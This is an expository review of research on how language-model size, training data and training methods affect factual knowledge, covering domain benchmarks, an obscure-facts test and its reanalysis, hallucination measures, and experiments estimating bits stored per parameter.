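Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, built a test of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese about water engineering, including dams, rivers and flood control. Ten large commercial models scored between 74% and 80%, while six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters scored between 41% and 68%.

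The large models' average lead over the small ones was greatest in hydraulics and river dynamics, at 23 points, and geotechnical engineering, at 22 points. It was 13 points in safety management and 9 points in industry standards. Average accuracy on reasoning and calculation questions rose from 50% to 78%, a relative gain of 56%. The relative gain was 33% on engineering application questions and 23% on basic concept questions.

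Hu and colleagues conclude that size mainly improves reasoning and calculation, and that knowledge of codes and regulations needs specialised training data. The claim about codes and regulations is plausible, because industry standards change often and may be rare in training text, and a larger model cannot store documents it was not trained on. The claim about size is less secure, because the commercial and small models differ in much more than size. The commercial group includes reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and reasoning at length could by itself raise calculation scores. Size also did not determine the ranking among the small models. GLM-4, with 32 billion parameters, came first, and going from 32 to 72 billion parameters barely improved the Qwen models.

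The medical tests separate recall from reading more clearly. MedMCQA tests recall of single medical facts, and the larger models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's pairs led by 10.8 points. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a published study and judges whether it supports a claim, so it does not have to remember the finding. The larger models led by only 1.3 points on this test. However, PubMedQA scores have hardly risen since 2023, so a ceiling on scores may also have narrowed the gap.

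Legal tasks show a similar pattern. Ovcharov (2026), in *UA-Legal-Bench*, gave 11 models Ukrainian court decisions. Identifying the type of case from the full text was easy, and Mistral AI's 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.5% against 97.4% for its 675-billion-parameter model. Predicting the court's ruling from the facts alone was much harder, and the same two models got 31.4% and 35.4% on a score that weights all six possible outcomes equally. Size mattered far more for Meta's models on that task, where the 8-billion-parameter model got 5.3% and the 70-billion-parameter model 40.6%. The size at which performance levels off therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the task.

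In chemistry, increasing model size mostly stopped helping at a fairly modest scale. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tested 40 open models in five size classes on school-level questions. The three best 7-billion-parameter models got about 90% on elementary questions, which left little room for larger models to improve. On questions from the JEE, an Indian engineering entrance exam, the three best 7-billion models scored 53% to 58%, the best 32-billion models 67% to 69% and the best 70-billion models 68% to 71%. A 14-billion model derived from Microsoft's Phi-4 scored higher than all of these, at 74%. Many of the 40 models are modified versions of the same few originals, so this sample also contains fewer independent models than its size suggests.

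### What else changes with size

Larger models usually see more training text and come from richer developers, so even a precise correlation between size and score would not show that extra parameters caused the higher scores. Researchers can try to separate the effects of size and amount of training text with a regression. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this for 41 open-weight models, including parameter count, number of training tokens and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. Only parameter count had a significant effect, of about 8 points for each tenfold increase. The three factors together accounted for 44% of the variation in scores. The test measured whether a model can follow a character's mistaken belief, which needs little specialised knowledge, so the result may not carry over to professional exams. A regression also cannot easily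 separate the two effects when large models have nearly always seen more text.

Proprietary models lead the finance, linguistics and medical rankings, but their sizes are undisclosed, so their scores could reflect greater size or better training. Sugiura and colleagues note that Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly beats GPT-6 Astra on a coding test, by 65.7% to 58.2%, but trails it by 10 points on Japanese finance. They suggest that the makers of open-weight models have caught up in areas they prioritise, such as coding, but not in specialised ones. A difference in size alone would not easily explain why the order reverses between subjects, though a larger model might have its greatest advantage on obscure facts.

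Contamination could skew the comparison between models in either direction. The Japanese exams took place after every training cutoff that developers had reported, but none of the nine open-weight models has a reported cutoff. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the two models that best support training recipe over size as an explanation, came out in October 2026, after all six exams, so their training data could have included the questions. Mistral Large 4 came out the same month but scored only 58.2%, so a late release did not guarantee a high score.

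Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the reconstruction rate correlated with accuracy at 0.87. But on questions that only the larger model of a pair answered correctly, its reconstruction rate was 6.5 points below its usual level, so memorised questions do not seem to explain the larger models' lead. This evidence is not conclusive, because the questions that only the larger model answered correctly are harder than average, and models reconstruct hard questions less often anyway.

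Familiarity with a test's format can raise a model's score even if none of the test questions were in its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated the computation used to pretrain each model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. At equal computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. When they trained every model on the same set of roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point.

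Two other tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), helped to show that newer models' lead on MMLU came from the format and not from leaked questions. Researchers normally score both tests by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without listing the options. Scored that way, newer and older models did about equally well at the same computation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Scoring MMLU without listed options also removed nearly all of their lead on that test.

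The same adjustment changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than random guessing at any size. After it, all three families followed nearly the same line. Among the older models, computation explained 95% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 63% before the adjustment. Much of the apparent difference in knowledge between developers' models may therefore be a difference in practice at multiple-choice questions. Nearly all current chat models have had such practice, so the effect may be smaller in the 2026 comparisons.

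That study, however, plots scores against pretraining computation, which combines model size and amount of training text. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B because the two had similar pretraining computation. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters, but Llama 3 8B was trained on several times as much text. On a plot of score against parameter count alone, Llama 3 8B would be far above the trend line, and the gap would look like evidence of a better training recipe, although much of it came from longer training.

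## Tests of obscure facts across open models

Tests of obscure facts should show most clearly whether parameter count determines how much a model knows, because reasoning and exam technique hardly help with them. Scores on these tests do rise with parameter count, but the largest test makes size look like a better predictor than it is, and the scores of models of the same size still differ by almost as much as we would expect from a tenfold difference in size.

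### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Li used GPT-5 to generate 401 of them, mostly easy ones. A model can't generate questions about facts it can't recall, so for the harder tiers Li used Wikidata, a public database of facts (557 questions), and publication records of computer science researchers (345). Li wrote the other 97 or took them from earlier versions of the test.

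Six "landmark" models determine which tier a question belongs to. A question is in tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six can answer.

| Tier | Landmark model | Example question | Size slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | 14.4 |
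| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | In what country is Tadekho Hill? | 2.2 |

A model's overall score is the plain average of its seven tier scores. The best-fitting line for the 93 open models is:

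score = 15.9 × log₁₀(size in billions) + 24.2

Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. As a check, Li removed one model at a time, refitted the line and used it to estimate the removed model's size from its score. Half of these estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. The band that should contain 90% of new models extends about 8 points on either side of the line.

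Size predicts scores on better-known tests less well. Li collected developers' published scores for some of the same models. Size accounted for 71% of the variation on MMLU and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need a lot of reasoning. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, it accounted for 90%. Some of the difference may be noise, because each developer runs these tests with its own settings, whereas Li ran every model the same way.

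### Why the slope depends on the questions

The overall score is an average of the tiers, so the overall slope is an average of the seven slopes in the table, which range from 2 to 30 points. Extra parameters make little difference for the best-known and most obscure facts, because nearly every model can name the capital of Norway and hardly any can locate Tadekho Hill. They matter most for facts that large models can recall and small ones can't. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 51% of the tier 3 questions and 3% of tier 5, while DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion answered 96% and 64%.

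The slope of 16 points for each tenfold increase therefore depends on this mix of questions. A test with only tier 4 questions would have a slope of about 30, and one with only tier 1 questions a slope of about 7. The same effect probably explains why the slope was much lower on the medical questions, which are now easy for the best models, than on the German tax exam.

### Total and active parameters

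The results of the German tax exam and the medical tests did not show whether total or active parameters are the better measure of size. Li's results favour total parameters, which accounted for 67% of the variation in scores across 41 mixture-of-experts models, compared with 41% for active parameters.

That gap overstates how much worse active parameters do. LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reanalysed an earlier version of the study in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They point out that the active counts nearly all lie between 10 and 40 billion, a narrow range that lowers R² by itself. Active parameters were only about 13% worse when measured by the error in the size estimates.

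Individual scores are more convincing. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total and about 37 billion active parameters, scored 69%. No dense model with between 27 and 49 billion parameters scored more than 52%. A line fitted to dense models alone gives 67% for a model with 671 billion parameters, though this is an extrapolation because hardly any dense models are that large. Knowledge seems to be spread across all the experts, including those not used for a given token, so total parameters are the better measure of size for a closed-book test.

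### Models of equal size that know different amounts

Ten of the open models have between 104 and 123 billion parameters, and their scores run from 47% to 61%. Cohere, a Canadian company, made two of them. Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, scored 47%, and the newer Command A, with 111 billion, scored 61%. The gap is 14.6 points before rounding, which on the line relating score to size corresponds to about an eightfold increase in size.

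DeepSeek V4 Flash is the furthest above the line of score against size. It has 284 billion parameters and scored 75%, which the line would predict for a model with 1.5 trillion. V4 Flash also matched the much larger V4 Pro on medical questions, and its successor beat three models in the trillion-parameter range on Japanese finance exams. DeepSeek's Flash models are unlikely to have done this well on three such different tests by chance, so the reason is probably their training recipe.

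Li names Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron-70B as the worst outliers and attributes both to post-training. In the paper's full results, Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, scored like a model of 35 billion, and Nemotron scored like one of 86 billion. These figures match the published scores and the fitted line. The paper also gives more extreme figures, 18 billion for Scout and 490 billion for Nemotron, which look like leftovers from an earlier scoring rule. Scout still clearly scores far below what its size predicts, but Nemotron's score is close to the prediction.

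The change in Nemotron's position suggests that some of the apparent differences in knowledge come from how willing each model is to guess. The earlier scoring rule took a point off for each wrong answer, and the current one does not. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%. On tier 5 questions the older model declined to answer 15% of the time and the newer one 85%. Anthropic does not publish the size of either model, so Sonnet 4 may also be smaller, but a change in refusals that large could account for most of the drop. By contrast, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fails to answer a hard question correctly, at least 98% of the time it has given a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that guesses this often is bound to get some guesses right.

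### The estimate for GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper became widely known for its estimates of undisclosed model sizes, especially its estimate that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. The paper used the fitted line to estimate each model's size from its score. Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the results and found two problems.

The first problem was that the paper did not match its code. That version took off a point for each wrong answer, so a model could score below zero on a tier. A model that got 5 of 100 questions right, got 90 wrong and declined the other 5 would score −85%. According to the paper, such scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most because they guess the most. Models with fewer than a billion parameters averaged about 5% with negative scores raised to zero and −39% without this change, whereas models with more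 than 500 billion averaged 57% with it and 51% without it.

The floor made the line flatter, with a slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase in parameters instead of 28. Each extra point of score corresponds to 17% more parameters with the floor and 9% more without it. GPT-5.5 scored well above the largest open models, so this difference compounded over the extra points.

The other problem was that, according to Sturb and LawrenceC, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with another computer scientist. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only answer marked correct was Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

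Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Removing the floor also reduced R² from 0.92 to 0.82. The corrected method was not clearly better for open models whose size is public. Its estimate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 424 to 760 billion, closer to the true 671 billion, while its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, went from too high at 3.1 trillion to too low at 680 billion. Sturb and LawrenceC see the drop for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on scoring choices, and do not offer 1.5 trillion as the model's true size.

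Li agreed in a comment under the post and listed the results of other reasonable choices. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. An AI agent had generated the paper and code in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them before publication.

The revised paper makes several changes:

- Wrong answers no longer lose points, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect.
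- An automatic check removed 89 ambiguous questions, which left 1,311 and raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910.
- Estimates for secret models appear as ranges. GPT-5.5 is now at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.
- The claim that every model scores close to zero on tier 7 is gone. It came from wrong answers cancelling out right ones, and the best models in fact answer between 22% and 28%.

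At the top end, the fitted line depends on open models of only two sizes, 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, and estimates for the leading proprietary models still lie beyond that range. The new rule also produces odd results. Its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 fall from 1.3 trillion to 538 billion to 236 billion parameters, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not smaller models.

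The relationship between size and score held up much better in the reanalysis than the estimates did. Sturb and LawrenceC found a slope of about 15 points separately for small, large, dense and mixture-of-experts models, with R² between 0.78 and 0.92 depending on the scoring. They also confirmed that release date barely improves the prediction once size is known, which matters for how fast small models can catch up.

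### How much of the correlation the design builds in

Neither the reanalysis nor the revision addresses another weakness, that the test questions were chosen according to which landmark models could answer them. By the definition of the tiers, a landmark answers every question up to its own tier and none above it. Five of the six landmarks are open models of known size. If they repeated their original answers, they would score from one seventh to five sevenths (14%, 29%, 43%, 57% and 71%). Those scores fit a straight line against the logarithm of model size, with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 17 points. Their actual scores were close to this, at 17%, 34%, 47%, 55% and 74%.

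The slope of 16 points largely reflects the sizes Li chose for the landmarks. Each tier is worth 14.3 points, and the open landmarks are on average about 6.7 times apart in size. With the same models and facts, landmarks three times apart would have produced a much steeper line, and landmarks twenty times apart a flatter one.

Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. Many of these questions were probably ambiguous, so dropping them was reasonable. But a question that a 7-billion-parameter model answers correctly and a 235-billion-parameter model doesn't is also evidence against size as an explanation. If size had no effect on the dropped questions, restoring them would lower the slope to roughly 13.5 points.

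Li tested 100 open models of known size but left seven out of the main fit, because they refused too many questions or because post-training had damaged them. The fit to the other 93 has an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for all 100. Leaving the seven out makes sense for estimating model sizes, but it removes some of the strongest evidence that training data and method affect scores as well as size.

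Li acknowledges that the landmarks' scores are inflated, but replies that the line still predicts those scores well when the landmarks are left out of the fit. This does not answer the objection, because leaving out those models does not change the questions. A better check would be to score the models on facts that nobody had sorted or filtered by the models' own answers.

The sorting does not fully explain the correlation, however. Four of the open landmarks are Qwen models from Alibaba, and the design does not force other developers' models into the same order. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 49%, and Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 47%, both close to the 47% of the 32-billion Qwen landmark. SimpleQA, whose questions Li did not choose, gave a similar R² of 0.90, though with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.98. Size clearly predicts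 knowledge of obscure facts across developers, but the R² of 0.91 probably overstates how well.

### What makes a fact easy to recall

Li also found that, for 78 Wikidata questions, the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Researchers' citation counts correlated at about 0.59 with recognition by the models. Some researchers with few citations were widely recognised, usually because they had created well-known software that other people write about.

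A subject's fame helps models less with its founding year than with its name. Among the most prominent subjects, models answered 73% of questions about names correctly but 47% of questions about founding years. Among the most obscure, they answered 30% and 26% correctly. The name of a famous bridge occurs in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. Founding years of journals were easier than the journals' prominence would suggest, and founding years of towns were much harder. The fact itself seems to need repeating in the training text, however famous its subject is. The same should apply to a minor exception in a famous tax statute, and a developer can supply the repetition by adding documents that state the exception.

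### A formula with both size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured both influences together, using a test that does not sort questions by the models' answers. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on a topic, in a standard citation format with no commentary. The 24 topics ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. They collected 8,913 references from 38 models, including variants of the same model.

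A program then looked up each reference in scholarly databases and compared its title, identifier, authors, year and venue with those of the closest real publication. This comparison gives a quality score between 0 and 1. A matching field raises the score, a contradicted field lowers it, and a field the program cannot confirm counts as zero. The title and the identifier have the most weight, a quarter each. A real paper with the wrong year therefore still gets most of the credit, while an invented one gets little or none.

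The main analysis covers 16 dense models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to the 384 combinations of model and topic:

quality = σ(α × log₁₀(P) + β × log₁₀(S) + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic occurs in the training data. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

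The paper also gives straight-line slopes, which are easier to interpret. Within the Llama family, quality rose by 22.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Across all four families, it rose by 8.0 points for each tenfold increase in the number of works on the topic.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 8.75 times as many as one with 8 billion, or 0.94 of a tenfold step, so its references should score about 21 points higher on the same topic. A drop of 21 points corresponds to a topic with about 430 times fewer publications, or 2.6 tenfold steps. The 70-billion model should therefore do about as well on a topic with 2,000 publications as the 8-billion model does on one with 870,000.

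This is only accurate near the middle of the curve. The slope of σ is steepest there, at α/4, so a slope of 0.224 implies that α is about 0.9. A tenfold increase in size would then raise a quality score of 50% to 71%, but 10% only to 21% and 90% only to 96%. Li's tiers show the same pattern, with extra parameters making little difference on questions that nearly every model or hardly any model could answer.

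Smith and colleagues explain the formula with superposition, the idea that a neural network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts must then overlap, so when the model recalls one, the others interfere. Frequent repetition in training strengthens a concept's signal, and a larger model has more dimensions, which weakens the interference. The model recalls a fact when the signal is stronger than the interference. The researchers present this account as consistent with their data, which cannot rule out other explanations for a curve of this shape.

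Size and topic frequency together accounted for 60% of the variation in quality across the four families, and for 74% to 94% within single families. Three of the four families gained between 21.8 and 23.8 points for each tenfold increase in size. The Qwen3 family gained 36.6, but its smallest model scored only 5% and was probably too small to recall references at all. Since most families gain about equally from size, one formula probably fits them worse together than separately because they start from different levels. A constant gap between families at the same size would be an effect of the training recipe.

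The within-family figures are weak evidence because each rests on three to six models. A straight line through three random points has an R² of 0.5 on average, so Smith and colleagues treat these fits as descriptive.

An R² of 0.60 is also not directly comparable with Li's 0.91, which describes one average per model over more than a thousand questions. The 0.60 describes scores based on at most ten references each, which are much noisier. The test is biased because each model chooses which references to give and will tend to choose the best-known ones. The number of works on a topic reflects both how often the training data repeats the topic's facts and how many facts there are to learn, and these could affect scores in opposite directions.

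### Knowing more and guessing less

Users who rely on a model's answers also need it to recognise when it doesn't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) presents a test that measures this separately, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including taxation, across business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer without tools and are told that it is better to decline than to be wrong.

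The test produces three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero.

When the test came out in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (81% of the 61% it did not get right), which puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, so its index was about −6, better than GPT-5's. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8, and only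 three of the 36 models scored above zero.

Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that larger open models generally knew more, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 at the top. Larger models did not reliably score better on the index, however. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored better than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 models because it guessed less. Grok 4's accuracy may be due to its size, which Elon Musk has put at 3 trillion parameters, but OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their models for comparison.

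The top model on the index also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Differences in training data would produce this pattern, as would differences in how readily each model declines questions in a given field. Size alone would not, because a model has the same number of parameters whatever the subject.

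This test probably does not favour large models the way Li's does. Jackson and colleagues checked that their questions were hard enough by trying them on models from many leading developers. Discarding questions that the strongest models find easy would, if anything, reduce those models' lead.

Scores have since risen sharply. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, which omits questions that had become too easy. Its size is secret, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the improvement came from more parameters. Hallucination rates are even less related to size than they were in 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. A model that small cannot know many of the answers, but its developer has trained it to decline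 when it doesn't know.

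## How many facts a given number of parameters can hold

Outsiders can't work out how much a parameter can store from scores on real questions, because they rarely know which facts a developer's training data contained or how often each one appeared. Several research teams have instead trained small models on invented or random material, so they know exactly how much there was to learn and can measure how much of it the model kept. The most common estimate is about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but only if training repeats each fact hundreds of times.

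### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million imaginary people. Each fact about them consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996). A program picked each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, then wrote short biographies from interchangeable sentence templates. Because the choices are random, reasoning cannot reveal where someone studied.

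The amount of knowledge is measurable in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n options takes log₂(n) bits. With 300 possible universities, a person's university costs 8.2 bits. A birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, costs 16. All the attributes of one person come to 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li then define

bits per parameter = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

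Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and P the number of parameters. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the model's remaining loss on names and on attributes, and they give the model credit for partly learned facts. A model that has narrowed a birth date down to 16 equally likely days is still missing 4 bits, so it gets credit for 12 of the date's 16 bits.

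For 10 million people, specifying which of the possible names are in use adds 4 bits per person, bringing the total to about 516 million bits. A model with 258 million parameters that stored all of this information would hold 2 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times. The best models on every dataset stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Deep and shallow models did equally well, and so did the Llama and Mistral designs. After some training on questions about half of the people in the data, the models could use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half.

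They also found that a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. This fits the finding in Li's test of obscure facts that total parameters predict scores better than active ones. Developers often round a model's parameters after training to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A heavily compressed copy of a model can therefore hold fewer facts than the original with the same number of parameters.

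### How training data changes the amount stored

When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Each appearance counts as one exposure, whatever the wording, so a single pass through a large web collection can expose a model to a famous fact a million times and to an obscure one twice.

Models can retain almost nothing of a fact they see only a few times. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes over the data and stopped improving at about 1,000. A filing-deadline exception that appears on five web pages is well below these thresholds.

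The form of the repetition matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on a single fixed biography of each person. These models stored nearly as many bits, but the researchers' earlier work had shown that knowledge learned this way is almost impossible to extract with questions. Repetition in another language may also help little. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, mixed invented facts into English and Arabic training text. Seeing a fact in one language was worth 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question in a 360-million-parameter model, and 5.9% as much in a 7-billion-parameter model. They trace the problem to languages that share no tokens. English and German share some, so English articles about German tax law would probably help a German answer more than this, though perhaps not much.

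The other text in the training data had the largest effect. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, made up of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The model stored about 20 times less of the useful information than without the junk, even though each useful fact still had 100 exposures. Raising the exposures to 300 reduced the loss to a factor of 3, and with 1,000 exposures the model still stored slightly less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk. But when the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. Real web text lies between these extremes, so a 20-fold loss is close to a worst case.

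Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss of stored knowledge by putting one special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia page. They did not tell the model that the token marked good text. With the token, the loss at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. At 100 exposures, the token therefore made a tenfold difference in stored knowledge between models of the same size that had seen the same facts equally often.

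Training order also matters, at least in the extreme case that Lu and colleagues tested. A model trained only on facts about who wrote which book recalled 76% of them. After further training on the longitudes of companies, it recalled none of the book facts. Ordinary pretraining mixes its documents, which should soften this effect, but facts that appear only early in training may still be lost.

### Other estimates of capacity

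In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, each with 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. A model that has memorised a string can be used to compress it, so they measured what each model stored by the number of bits saved. As they added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so the extra precision mostly went unused.

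Some of the gap between 3.6 and 2 probably comes from the task. A random string contains only content to memorise, while the biographies also require a model to handle English sentences and connect each name to the right values. The number of exposures also differed. The published training settings imply that a string in a set of 16,000 appeared about 128,000 times, while a string in the largest set, of 8 million, appeared only 256 times. The model trained on the largest set stored little more than half as much.

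Lu and colleagues measured capacity in real facts instead of bits. Their main source was a table of 10 million companies with 22 fields, including founding date, legal representative and longitude. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could recall with 95% accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with parameter count, and a line fitted to models of up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found a roughly linear relationship, but measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter, using random labels.

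In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) also found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. They searched thoroughly for the best training settings and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, forty times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li used. When they counted every parameter, their six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. They also report that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. This appears to contradict the 2-bit figure, but the exponential claim leaves out the embedding table, the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers. Every entity in their data had its own row in that table, which held 99% of the parameters at the largest size.

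*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) supports this with a proof that one transformer block, the repeating unit of these models, can store F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F × log(F). Naming one of F possible answers takes log₂(F) bits, so the block can store a constant number of bits per parameter.

These figures are measurements, and the only strict limit on capacity is the number of bits used to store each parameter, usually 8 or 16. Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best possible parameter values, so their method gives only a lower bound on capacity. The models measured had at most about half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so any figure for a 10-billion or trillion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

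### What a 10-billion-parameter model could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters can hold 20 billion bits. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, since it could be any of roughly 500 years. The model could therefore hold about 2.2 billion such facts.

The public database Wikidata contained about 15 billion three-part facts when Lu and colleagues wrote. They estimate from their fitted line that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, to memorise them all in 100 training passes. A model with 10 billion parameters would hold a hundredth of those facts. The other rows of the table assume 9 bits per fact.

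| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Facts in a 10-billion model | Share of Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 4.0 billion | 27% |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 2.2 billion | 15% |
| Biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 1.1 billion | 7% |
| Company and Wikidata facts, 100 passes (Lu and colleagues) | not measured | 150 million | 1% |
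| Biographies, 100 exposures, seven eighths junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | about 0.05 | 56 million | 0.4% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 70, and by a factor of 40 even within one team's experiments on the same kind of facts. Lu and colleagues' results probably differ from the others partly because nine bits is too few for many Wikidata facts, since picking out one person among 10 million takes 23 bits. Basareh and colleagues also argue that Lu's team trained for too few passes and tuned only some of the training settings.

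Allen-Zhu and Li write that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, which they put at 20.5 billion words. This claim depends on how much knowledge that text contains, which they did not measure but believe to be less than 14 billion bits, or about 0.7 bits per word.

### Why facts take up space and skills compress

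Li uses these capacity figures to argue that size matters permanently for factual knowledge, whatever happens to training methods. The argument goes as follows.

1. Some facts do not follow from anything else. Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, began in 2014, and no reasoning would reveal the year.
2. Such a fact has a minimum cost in bits, which depends on how many answers were possible.
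3. A parameter holds only a few bits.
4. A model that recalls a given number of these facts must therefore have at least a certain number of parameters.
5. A skill is a procedure that covers any number of cases, so its cost does not grow with the cases, and better training can find a more compact version of it.
6. Progress in training methods can therefore shrink the number of parameters a skill needs, but not the number that arbitrary facts need.

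Multiplication illustrates the difference between facts and skills. A model that stored the product of every ordered pair of three-digit numbers separately would need room for 810,000 products, whereas the method taught in schools fits on a page and also works for longer numbers.

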